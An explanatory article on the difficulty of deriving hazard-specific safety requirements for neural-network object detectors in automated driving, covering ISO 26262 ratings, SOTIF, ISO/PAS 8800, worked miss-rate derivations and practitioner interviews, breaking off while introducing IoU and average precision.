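# Why hazard-specific safety requirements are hard to meet with neural perception in automated driving

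## Hazard analysis and neural perception: the background

An automated vehicle detects objects on the road with a perception network, a deep neural network that uses camera, lidar or radar data to identify each object's class and position. Safety engineering for road vehicles is older than these networks and works one hazard at a time. A hazard is a behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. For each hazard, engineers derive a hazard-specific requirement, which is a measurable demand on the components that could cause it. Such requirements are hard to set for perception networks.

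Suppose a child steps off the kerb at dusk in front of a driverless vehicle. A safety engineer gives this hazardous situation its own entry in the hazard analysis. Because the child could die and nobody in the vehicle can brake, the network must detect the child early enough for the vehicle to stop. The engineer wants evidence that the network meets this specific requirement, however well it detects trucks and traffic lights.

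For a machine-learning engineer, the same child is one labelled box in one image from a very large collection. Training lowers the average error over the whole collection, and a child at dusk normally counts as much in that average as a parked van at noon. The engineer can measure how often the network finds pedestrians and try to raise that rate, but has no separate setting for children at dusk, so nothing the engineer can adjust corresponds to the hazard in the safety engineer's requirement.

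### From a hazard to a safety goal

The main standard for the safety engineer's half of this is ISO 26262, now in its second edition of 2018. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Early in development a team lists the hazards of the system and pairs each with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone. Each pair is a hazardous event, and the team rates it on three scales:

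- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs in most driving).
- Controllability runs from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level below A is QM, for "quality management", where ordinary development practice is enough. The standard uses a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the three digits. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For hazardous events of the highest severity, S3, the rule gives the following levels.

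| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The example of the child at dusk shows how to use this table. A car that hits a pedestrian at town speed can kill, so severity is S3. A vehicle that works in a city meets people crossing the road on nearly every trip, so a team would probably choose E4 for exposure. With an attentive driver who can see the child and brake, controllability might be C1, which gives a total of 8 and ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability is C3, which gives a total of 10 and ASIL D. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262*, controllability can be expected to rise to C3 in general from automation level 3, where the system drives and a person only has to take over on request.

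Once the inputs are chosen, the level can be looked up mechanically, but choosing them takes judgment. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collects 3,000 hazardous events from industrial projects, all involving unintended drive force. Two functional-safety engineers reviewing the same events agreed on roughly 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer then settled the disagreements. Nine large language models did far worse than the engineers on the ratings, although their descriptions of who was at risk were mostly good. The best model scored 0.261 for the ASIL on a scale where 1 is perfect, and misjudged controllability was one of the main causes of the errors.

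The ASIL depends partly on how finely the analysts divide driving situations, because a narrower situation has lower exposure. If the team treats "pedestrian crossing" as one situation, its exposure is E4. If they separate out "child, dusk, low sun, between parked cars", that much rarer situation might be rated only E2, and the same fatal collision would then be assigned ASIL B instead of ASIL D. Testers face a similar choice when they divide a dataset.

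Every hazardous event above QM gets a safety goal, and *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes these goals as the top-level requirements from which all later safety requirements derive. For the child, the goal could be "The vehicle shall not collide with a pedestrian crossing its path." The goal has the same ASIL as its event, and engineers then divide it among components. The brakes must deliver a certain deceleration, the planner must request braking in time, and the perception network must report the pedestrian. Each of these requirements normally inherits ASIL D. The level sets how rigorous the development and checks have to be, but it does not specify how often a detector may miss a child, which has to be determined separately.

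Finally, the developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument follows the same tree as the requirements. If the developer can't support the claim at the bottom, that the network reports crossing pedestrians in time, the goal above it is also unsupported unless another component compensates for the network.

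The "stated use" is mostly the operational design domain, the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive. It determines which hazards the analysis has to cover. An operator who runs the vehicle only in full daylight can leave the child at dusk out of the analysis, but can't carry passengers in the evening.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers components that break or contain mistakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, explicitly excludes the system's nominal performance from its scope. If the camera and computer work and the software runs exactly as its developers built it, but the network still does not detect a child, no component has failed in the sense of ISO 26262.

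ISO 21448 covers this case. ISO (2022) calls its subject the safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, and names machine learning among the technologies for which it matters. The standard describes harm as the end of a chain:

1. A triggering condition occurs. This is a specific circumstance in the driving scenario, such as low sun behind the child.
2. It activates a functional insufficiency, a weakness that was there all along. The network might separate dark figures from bright backgrounds poorly.
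3. The component produces a wrong output (an "output insufficiency" in the standard's vocabulary). Here the network reports no pedestrian.
4. The vehicle behaves hazardously. It does not brake.

Whether the child is harmed then depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether the child jumps back. The same chain also applies to false detections. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

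A wrong output does not always lead to harm. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a paper from the supplier Bosch, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) imagine a network that meets an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop. The vehicle may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it still stops if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also orders a stop. Other components can also prevent harm. A missed child, for example, is less dangerous if the lidar reports an obstacle in the same place. ISO distinguishes a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour on its own from one that does so only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. The danger of an error therefore depends on the situation and on the rest of the vehicle, which complicates any requirement on the network.

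SOTIF analysis reuses much of the older method. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how analysts apply the same severity, exposure and controllability classes and then set acceptance criteria, such as an upper bound on the crash rate for each severity class. The larger change is that SOTIF has to deal with scenarios that nobody has listed. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains how SOTIF divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know them and whether they are hazardous. Developers then work to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A team that has identified low sun as a triggering condition can test for it, but has to rely on broad testing and on monitoring vehicles after release for scenarios it has never thought of, such as a child in a reflective raincoat.

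### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives much detail about trained networks. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full International Standard. It contains a causal model of errors in AI components, a lifecycle for developing them, a method for deriving safety requirements on them, and chapters on data, testing and operation.

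Two of its limits matter in the case of the child at dusk. It does not cover hazard analysis, so the safety goal has to come from the other standards. It also does not specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptable, because ISO concedes that applications of AI differ too much and the state of the art changes too quickly. Instead, it offers principles that each project uses to build its own assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI component.

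Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) criticise this division of labour in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by researchers from TU Braunschweig and several companies, including Mercedes-Benz and MAN. They write that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace safety from the vehicle down to the AI component but gives no specific method for doing so. The criticism looks fair, although the specification does contain a workflow for refining requirements once they have reached the AI component, including a section on metrics and thresholds. The weak point is the step before that, in which developers must translate the requirement that the vehicle not hit the child into a score the network must achieve.

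The 2024 text is still current, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned two preliminary projects that would have revised it as a PAS. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first projects of a new series planned as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements, and later parts will cover the specifics of machine learning. Another project, listed by the German standards body DIN as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026 and may partly address the gap that Nolte and colleagues describe. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are also under revision, so a developer who writes a safety case in late 2026 works from three documents that ISO intends to replace.

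### How a detector works

The perception network that matters most for the child is the object detector. To train one, people first draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label each box with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car". The network starts with arbitrary values for its parameters, often many millions of numbers, and produces its own boxes. A formula called the loss measures how far these are from the human labels. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole set many times. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the network detects pedestrians using whatever features helped lower the average loss during training.

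In use, the detector produces many candidate boxes for each image, with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each box. Developers choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. The detector can then fail to report a real object (a miss, or false negative) or report an object that does not exist (a false alarm, or false positive). Testers count these errors by comparing the reported boxes with the labelled ones and accepting a match when the two overlap enough.

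Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false ones. Suppose the child at dusk gets a score of 0.35 and a shadow on a hedge gets 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the software drops both, and the vehicle does not brake for the child. With a threshold of 0.3, it keeps both, and on another evening the vehicle brakes hard for a shadow while a van follows close behind. No threshold can keep this child and drop this shadow, because the shadow has the higher score. Braking without cause is also a hazard, with its own rating and safety goal, so changing the threshold to reduce one hazard increases the other.

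Developers can set a lower confidence threshold for pedestrians than for trucks, and could lower it further after sunset, which would cause more false alarms in the evening. But the detector's classes come from its labels, and "child at dusk" is usually not among them. Abrecht and colleagues also point out that a network's confidence is typically poorly calibrated, and that developers cannot read it as the probability of being right.

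To find out how a detector performs under one condition, testers look at a slice, the part of the dataset that shares that condition. An average over the whole dataset can hide poor performance on a slice. For example, a hypothetical test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, including 100 children at dusk, the group the safety goal covers. If the detector misses 30 of those children and 170 of the other pedestrians, its miss rate is 2% overall but 30% on the slice. This is one reason Abrecht and colleagues consider average scores insufficient for safety. Testers can only use a slice if somebody has thought of the condition and the dataset records it and contains enough examples.

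### Why no part of the network belongs to one hazard

Once testers have found the 30%, the obvious next step is to repair whatever causes it. Abrecht and colleagues give the fullest account of why this is hard, in a list of fourteen "safety concerns". They use the term for sources of functional insufficiencies, so a concern comes one step before the SOTIF chain begins. They sort the fourteen into four groups and regard two as specific to deep learning.

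| Group | Safety concerns | Specific to deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can fully specify the operational design domain; data cover it incompletely; the world changes over time | No |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; development data that differ from the field | Yes |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of choices in model building; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness under small changes of input; incomprehensibility | Yes |
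| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between intention, specification and implementation; scores that ignore safety; unknown outputs in rare cases | No |

The "No" entries support Nolte and colleagues' argument that much of what people blame on AI comes from driving in an open world. A pedestrian detector with hand-written rules would also fail on children its programmers had not imagined. Hand-written rules differ from neural networks in what engineers can do after the failure. With hand-written rules, they might discover that the program ignores figures under 1.2 metres, change that constant, and look up every other function that uses it. They can review the repair before anyone drives with it.

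A trained network has no such constant. Its developers choose the architecture, the data and the loss, but training determines which features it extracts from an image. According to Abrecht and colleagues, most of these features are hard to analyse formally and hard for people to interpret. The network does have parts in a computational sense, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex on identifying software units within neural networks. It usually has an output for "pedestrian", but that output depends on layers that are also used to detect cars, cyclists and signs, at noon as well as at dusk, so an engineer cannot pick out the parameters responsible for detecting children in poor light and change only those.

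The engineers can retrain the network with more dusk images or give those images more weight. This often helps, but it changes shared parameters, so it may also change the network's behaviour in cases it used to handle well. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on other cases, and that training against adversarial inputs (images altered to fool the network) can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. They also note that two networks with equally good loss can have completely different weaknesses. The retrained network may therefore perform well on average and still have a new weakness, which the engineers have to find by testing because they cannot find it by inspecting the network.

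## Turning a hazard into a requirement on the network

Engineers who test a retrained network for new weaknesses need to know how many misses are acceptable. The ASIL does not specify this limit, so someone has to derive it from the hazard. Few published works derive an actual number. The clearest example comes from aviation, where regulators assign a permitted probability to each class of failure.

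### From flight hours to a miss rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyzes an emergency braking aid for taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a deep neural network detects "No Entry" signs in the images, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. If the network misses the sign, the crew gets no warning. A pedestrian detector in a car has much the same parts: a camera, a network that processes one image at a time, and ordinary software that uses several images to determine whether the object is really there.

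The derivation has five steps.

1. Set the target. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure. Aviation guidance permits minor failures with a probability of up to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.
2. Give the network its share. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into a failure of the whole, divides the target among the components. The learned component gets $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or one missed sign in 5,000.
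3. Count the images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes deliver 6 m/s², and detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign. Reacting and braking use up about 66 of those metres. The remaining 19 metres last 1.2 seconds, and in that time the network processes 12 images.
4. Choose a confirmation threshold. The software behind the network reports a sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven misses therefore lose the sign.
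5. Solve for the miss rate. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of losing the sign is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This sum reaches the target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1 to leave a margin, which gives a requirement that a machine-learning team can test: the network shall miss the sign in at most 10% of the images that contain one. At a miss rate of 0.1, the sum is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the target.

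The tolerable rate depends on the confirmation threshold, rising from about 0.09 to 0.18 in Pai's calculation as the number of required hits falls from seven to five. A lower threshold loosens the requirement on the network but also lets more false alarms through. Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms by assuming that nothing else in the scene looks like a "No Entry" sign, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic. The omission would matter more in a car, because braking for a shadow is a hazard with its own safety goal.

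### How much depends on independent misses

The formula assumes that misses are independent from one image to the next. But the twelve images show the same sign in the same light within about a second, so if glare hides the sign from the network in one image, it probably does so in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all twelve images or in none. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then means that the network misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

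Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, and the average miss rate does not show where. The four hypothetical networks in this table all miss 10% of the images.

| How the misses fall | Share of signs lost | Compared with the target of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| The network never sees 1 sign in 100; its other misses are independent | 0.01 | 50 times |
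| Images fail in blocks of four | 0.028 | 140 times |
| All twelve images fail together | 0.1 | 500 times |

Only the first network is good enough. The network that never detects one sign in a hundred is probably the closest to the problem of the child at dusk, because it does well on nearly everything and fails consistently on a rare kind of object. To meet the target, the signs it never detects could make up no more than one in 5,000, however well it did on the rest.

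Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series and are not independent. A network without memory that always gives the same answer to the same image will make correlated errors. Pai argues that the independence assumption is used only to write the requirements, and that developers must verify them on real, correlated sequences. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best and the worst possible behaviour, so requirements derived from them are the minimum a network has to meet.

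This defence holds only for tests of whole approaches to signs. Testing those against the target of one in 5,000 would catch the three bad networks in the table. But the derivation was meant to yield a figure for single images, and all three networks satisfy that figure. A good network can also fail it. One that missed exactly every second image would never lose a sign, but its miss rate would be 50%, five times the 10% limit. Without independence, the limit is neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the target.

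The assumption that misses are independent matters more as the target gets stricter. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports an interview with an engineer who gave the example of a top-level requirement not to collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. Suppose a driverless car encounters ten crossing pedestrians an hour and relies on one network to see them. To meet the requirement, the network may lose only one pedestrian in ten billion. With the same rule of 6 hits in 12, independent misses would permit a miss rate of about 1.5% per image, which sounds achievable. If the misses occur together, the permitted rate is one in ten billion. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 100 million, compared with about 600 in the aircraft example.

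### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

The best-known road example uses no probabilities. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), a paper from Bosch and the University of York, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues start from a single vehicle-level requirement that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They restrict the operational design domain to British roads in daylight and assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Either restriction would exclude a child who steps off the kerb at dusk away from the crossing.

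From the vehicle requirement they derive three numbers for the object detector:

- It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
- In a sequence of images, it should not miss any object in more than 1 of 5 frames.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

The reasons for these numbers vary in strength. The 50 metres is meant to be the distance in which a car can stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, slowing by 20 km/h every second. Braking at that rate takes 3 seconds and only 25 metres, so half the distance is a reserve that the paper does not explain. The rate is also rather high for comfortable braking. At a gentler 2 m/s², the car would need about 70 metres, and the detector would have to recognise figures that appear smaller in the image. The limit of 1 frame in 5 is based on the camera delivering 30 images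 per second and the next component ignoring changes that last a single frame. The 50 centimetres is a judgement about what leaves a sufficient margin.

The wording of the frame limit allows two readings. If the limit applies to every run of five frames, it has an advantage over Pai's miss rate because it forbids clusters of misses directly, without anyone having to assume that misses are independent. If it is only an average, the detector could miss 20 frames in a row out of 100, and a car at 60 km/h covers 11 metres in that time. Neither reading includes a probability, so a tester who finds one violation in a million sequences could not tell from the requirement whether the detector passes.

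Gauerhof and colleagues then write fourteen requirements for the data and check whether JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian videos, meets them. Some are precise, such as the requirement that a labelled box be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Others require a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, weather or distances. JAAD fails many of the requirements. Its videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so they show no British pelican crossings. They also lack fog, running pedestrians and people with umbrellas, and most of the pedestrians are much closer to the camera than 50 metres.

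The detector that the team trained on these videos had an average miss rate of 29% across a range of false-alarm levels for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. The rate was 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels and 8% for fully visible pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels. The detector was weakest on small figures, which in practice means distant people and children. The team could not test the frame limit, the only requirement that addresses runs of misses, because it lacked the software.

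### From missed frames to crashes

Gauerhof and colleagues don't connect their numbers to a crash rate. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo and the supplier DENSO, offer a template for making this connection. They look for sequences of perception errors that would make the vehicle do something dangerous in a particular situation. For each one, the probability of a crash is a product of three factors:

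$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{error sequence} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation and error sequence})$$

The hazard analysis already supplies a rough value for the first factor, exposure, and simulation can provide the third. Only the second depends on the network, and Salay and colleagues split it by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded scenes. The total risk from perception errors is the sum of the three factors' products over all situations, plus an allowance for situations nobody listed.

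The worked example is a stopped car ahead. A lidar detector called PointPillars processes 10 frames per second in a car with a top speed of 40 km/h. A tracker then follows objects from frame to frame and drops an object only after the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. Physics and simulation show that the shortest interruption of braking that could cause a collision lasts 0.48 seconds, which rounds up to 5 frames. This is the worst case, in which the interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and the vehicle accelerates throughout. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames before a crash is possible.

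On test images with a car ahead, the detector missed that car in 5.2% of ordinary scenes and 4.5% of crowded ones. The team uses the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals, 6.7% and 11%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ in ordinary scenes and $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$ in crowded ones. Weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are, these probabilities give about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches.

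The team assumes an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. The bound then works out to one crash in 5,000 kilometres, or about 125 hours of driving at top speed. It is deliberately pessimistic because it also assumes that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. Almost 90% of the estimated risk comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them. The test set contained only 67 such frames, and this small sample raised the upper limit to 11%. Much of the estimated risk therefore reflects uncertainty about the network.

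This calculation accommodates dependent errors better than Pai's because its formula can change with the condition. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by a car's reflective surface will persist. But their worked example assumes independence throughout, which they concede is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame. If the detector never recognises one in every 1,000 stopped vehicles, perhaps a trailer with an odd load, those vehicles alone would produce a dangerous sequence in one of every 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated total.

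The example also shows why a limit on runs of misses is useful. A detector that missed 20% of frames at random would reach 14 misses in roughly one approach in five. A detector that never missed more than 1 frame in any 5 consecutive frames could also miss 20% overall, but the tracker would never lose the car.

### Where the derivation stalls

All three derivations assume that someone has already defined what the network must detect. This is easy in the aircraft example, because a "No Entry" sign is manufactured to a fixed design, but pedestrians have no such design. A requirement on ordinary software can state the correct output for every permitted input, whereas the correct output for a pedestrian detector is whatever box a human annotator drew. Gauerhof and colleagues noticed the missing umbrellas because they thought about British weather. Another team might have thought of someone carrying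 a ladder, and neither team could check its cases against a complete list.

Hazard analyses that start from the weaknesses of networks run into the same difficulty. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply the method of ISO 26262 to five such weaknesses, including poor generalisation and slow computation. For each, they rate severity, exposure and controllability and formulate a safety goal. The goal for poor generalisation is to reliably detect objects in diverse and previously unseen scenarios, and the goal for slow computation is to deliver results within safety-critical deadlines. Neither goal contains a miss rate or a number of milliseconds. The analysis correctly identifies what could go wrong, but a developer must still derive all the measurable requirements on the network from these goals.

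Even with a usable definition of a pedestrian, the template by Salay and colleagues needs a separate claim, with its own test data, for each combination of driving situation, perception condition and type of error. Twenty situations, ten conditions and two types of error would make 400 claims. They would all share one risk budget, so adding claims leaves less allowable risk for each. The published example covers one situation and two conditions and leaves the rest as an unknown remainder.

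For that remainder, the paper suggests using an American catalogue of crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for everything else. This assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers. That assumption seems doubtful for perception errors, because human drivers hardly ever hit a pedestrian after failing to recognise someone in an unusual costume as a person.

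Some hazards never produce a requirement, because the hazard analysis rates the function as QM, the class below ASIL A. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Qualcomm, describes a hands-off driving feature that may operate only on suitable roads, which a perception component identifies. If the component wrongly approves a road, drivers may take their hands off the wheel where they still need to steer. The paper rates unintended activation as QM under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same event has a severity of 2 and a controllability of 2, and the standard requires a closer look at any hazard with both ratings above zero.

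The QM rating also depends on how rare the analysts consider the situation. Under the rule of adding the digits, severity 2 and controllability 2 give QM only if exposure is E2 or lower. At E3, the function would get ASIL A. The example shows that a QM rating does not rule out injuries, but it doesn't show how likely they are. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit.

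### What engineers say about it

Interviews suggest that companies run into these obstacles in practice. Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants, recruited mainly through the Swedish automotive industry, included product owners, machine-learning engineers, test engineers and a safety engineer. Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in every interview, and 90% of the participants discussed it.

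Several participants said that the traditional method works only down to a certain level. One participant could estimate from a vehicle function how accurate perception had to be, but could not say how precise the annotations in the training data had to be without knowing how the software worked. That question went to the developers, who had to translate it again, and with so many translations it was "easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements and expected to start with a rough set and learn the rest through testing.

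They also had trouble with the numbers. One asked whether a detector that finds every object would be good enough if half of its reports were false. Another wanted to know how to measure coverage: "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" Two mentioned clients whose requirements were clear and precise but turned out to be unachievable. One participant described splitting the task among several sensors and algorithms so that each gets a more reasonable requirement. Errors that occur together are a problem for this strategy (see "Compensating for network errors elsewhere in the vehicle").

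*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) uses the same seven group interviews to report on data and annotation. It found that there is no common measure of how varied a dataset is and that manual annotation is inconsistent. The paper adds detail but isn't independent confirmation, because the sample is the same.

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) provides similar evidence from a separate sample. It draws on interviews with ten people, two of them academics, who work on critical machine-learning systems in the automotive and telecommunications sectors. It identifies 17 challenges in six groups. One challenge is that training data selection is disconnected from the system requirements.

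Six of the ten said they lacked requirements on the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. One recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Five said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing these models. One of them pointed out that ISO 26262 gives permitted failure rates for hardware but none for software. This gap explains much of the difference from aviation, because it leaves a team in the car industry without the figure from which Pai's derivation starts.

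In both samples, experienced people in different roles and companies had trouble with the same step, turning requirements on a vehicle function into requirements on the data and the network. Neither sample is large or random, and both predate the publication of ISO/PAS 8800, so they can't show how common these problems are across the industry.

### When a derived number goes out of date

A number that was right on the day of its derivation may not stay right. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, call the result requirements debt: incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that pile up and cause trouble later. They interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. (The paper speaks of 13 companies, but its list of participants names 11.)

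In their account, the debt arises because networks, sensors and standards change faster than the documents. After retraining, a network may behave differently from its written specification, a mismatch they call semantic drift. When a new camera or lidar changes the resolution, range and field of view, engineers may update the requirements for the sensor but not for the software that combines the sensor data. Each software update can also invalidate earlier test results, adding to the backlog of checks.

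The stopped-car example shows how sensitive a derived number can be. Suppose a team changes the tracker so that it drops an object after 5 missed frames instead of 9. A dangerous sequence then needs only 10 misses, and its probability in ordinary scenes rises nearly 300 times, from about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$. The network and its miss rate have not changed. If the tracker team does not tell the perception team, the old requirement stays in the documents and the network continues to pass it.

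One practitioner, a machine-learning engineer, described a policy that conflicts more directly with hazard-specific requirements. The engineer would accept worse results in one area as long as better results in another made up for them. That is sensible for a product measured by its average performance, but under hazard-specific requirements, better detection of trucks can't offset worse detection of children unless someone goes back to the risk budget and shows that both still meet their limits. Saeeda and Abraham treat unclear rules for such regressions as a source of debt. Their study explains how the debt builds up, but it does not measure how much of it companies have or whether it has caused accidents.

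### Partial specifications and human performance

Even without a complete specification, a developer can set precise requirements for part of the behaviour and leave the rest open. The limits on position and missed frames at the crossing work this way, as does the error pattern in the stopped-car example, which covers only the vehicle directly ahead. Physical rules can also help. Pavlitska and colleagues mention networks that confidently report pedestrians floating in mid-air, and a developer can prohibit such reports without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

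Developers can also start with an incomplete requirement and revise it as failures turn up. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, tried this on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and a simple braking controller. They separate the requirement (avoid collisions with pedestrians) from the specification of the system and the assumptions about the world, such as that pedestrians are visible. If the system meets its specification and the assumptions hold, it should satisfy the requirement. A program generates scenarios with different pedestrians, clothing, distances and weather to find cases where the system violates the requirement.

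The original detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The researchers recorded small size in the image as an obstacle to meeting the requirement, then looked for a remedy in the data, the network, the rest of the system or the requirement itself. Their revised requirements specify limits on visibility, thresholds for confidence and computing time, and how firmly the car must brake when the detector's confidence is low. These are much easier to test than "avoid collisions with pedestrians".

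A danger of this method is that a team can also make a failure disappear by narrowing the assumptions. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this by asking whether each failure occurred under conditions the car should be able to handle. They excluded extreme fog but counted the simulator's 50% fog setting as a valid test, and the detector missed the children in it. People still have to decide which conditions the car should handle. The method also finds only failures within the range of scenarios somebody has described. With 15 runs for most configurations and 5 per type of pedestrian in fog, the experiments could expose weaknesses but could not show that a failure was as rare as a strict target requires.

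Human vision offers another reference. Pai cites a 2022 method by Hu, Marsso and colleagues that bases reliability requirements on image changes that do not affect how well people see. For instance, if people can still recognise a child after a certain amount of blur is added, the network should too. The developer only has to measure how much blur people can cope with, without defining "child". This helps, but the requirement compares the network's performance before and after a change, so it does little for a child the network missed in the clear image. People also overlook children at dusk, and a safety goal may require the network to do better.

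Human performance can also set the target for the whole vehicle. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, one principle for accepting risk under ISO 21448 is that the automated function be no riskier than a competent human driver or the system it replaces. This gives car makers a starting figure, which ISO 26262 does not provide for software. But the figure measures crashes, and drivers avoid crashes by slowing down, guessing what others will do and looking twice, as well as by recognising pedestrians. To turn it into a miss rate for the network, developers must work out which sequences of misses lead to a crash and how often misses occur together.

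## Scoring detection errors by the danger they cause

A limit on misses requires a rule for what counts as a miss. Detectors rarely place a box exactly on a child, so testers have to decide how far off the box can be before they count the child as undetected. The standard rule and the scores based on it don't account for how dangerous an error is. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed several kinds of replacement that weight each error by the danger it could cause on the road.

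### What the standard scores measure

The usual rule relies on the overlap score, also called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that the detected box $D$ and the true box $G$ share by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

A detected box is scored by how well it overlaps the object's true box, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that the image benchmark Pascal VOC accepts a match from 0.5 and the driving benchmark KITTI from 0.7. A box below the threshold counts as two errors, a missed object and a false alarm.

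Average precision (AP) combines the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Testers lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians and a detector makes five reports. From most to least confident, the reports are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Each right report adds ¼ to recall. Precision is 1 at the first two right reports and ¾ at the third, so AP is ¼ × (1 + 1 + ¾), or 0.69. The mean of AP over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

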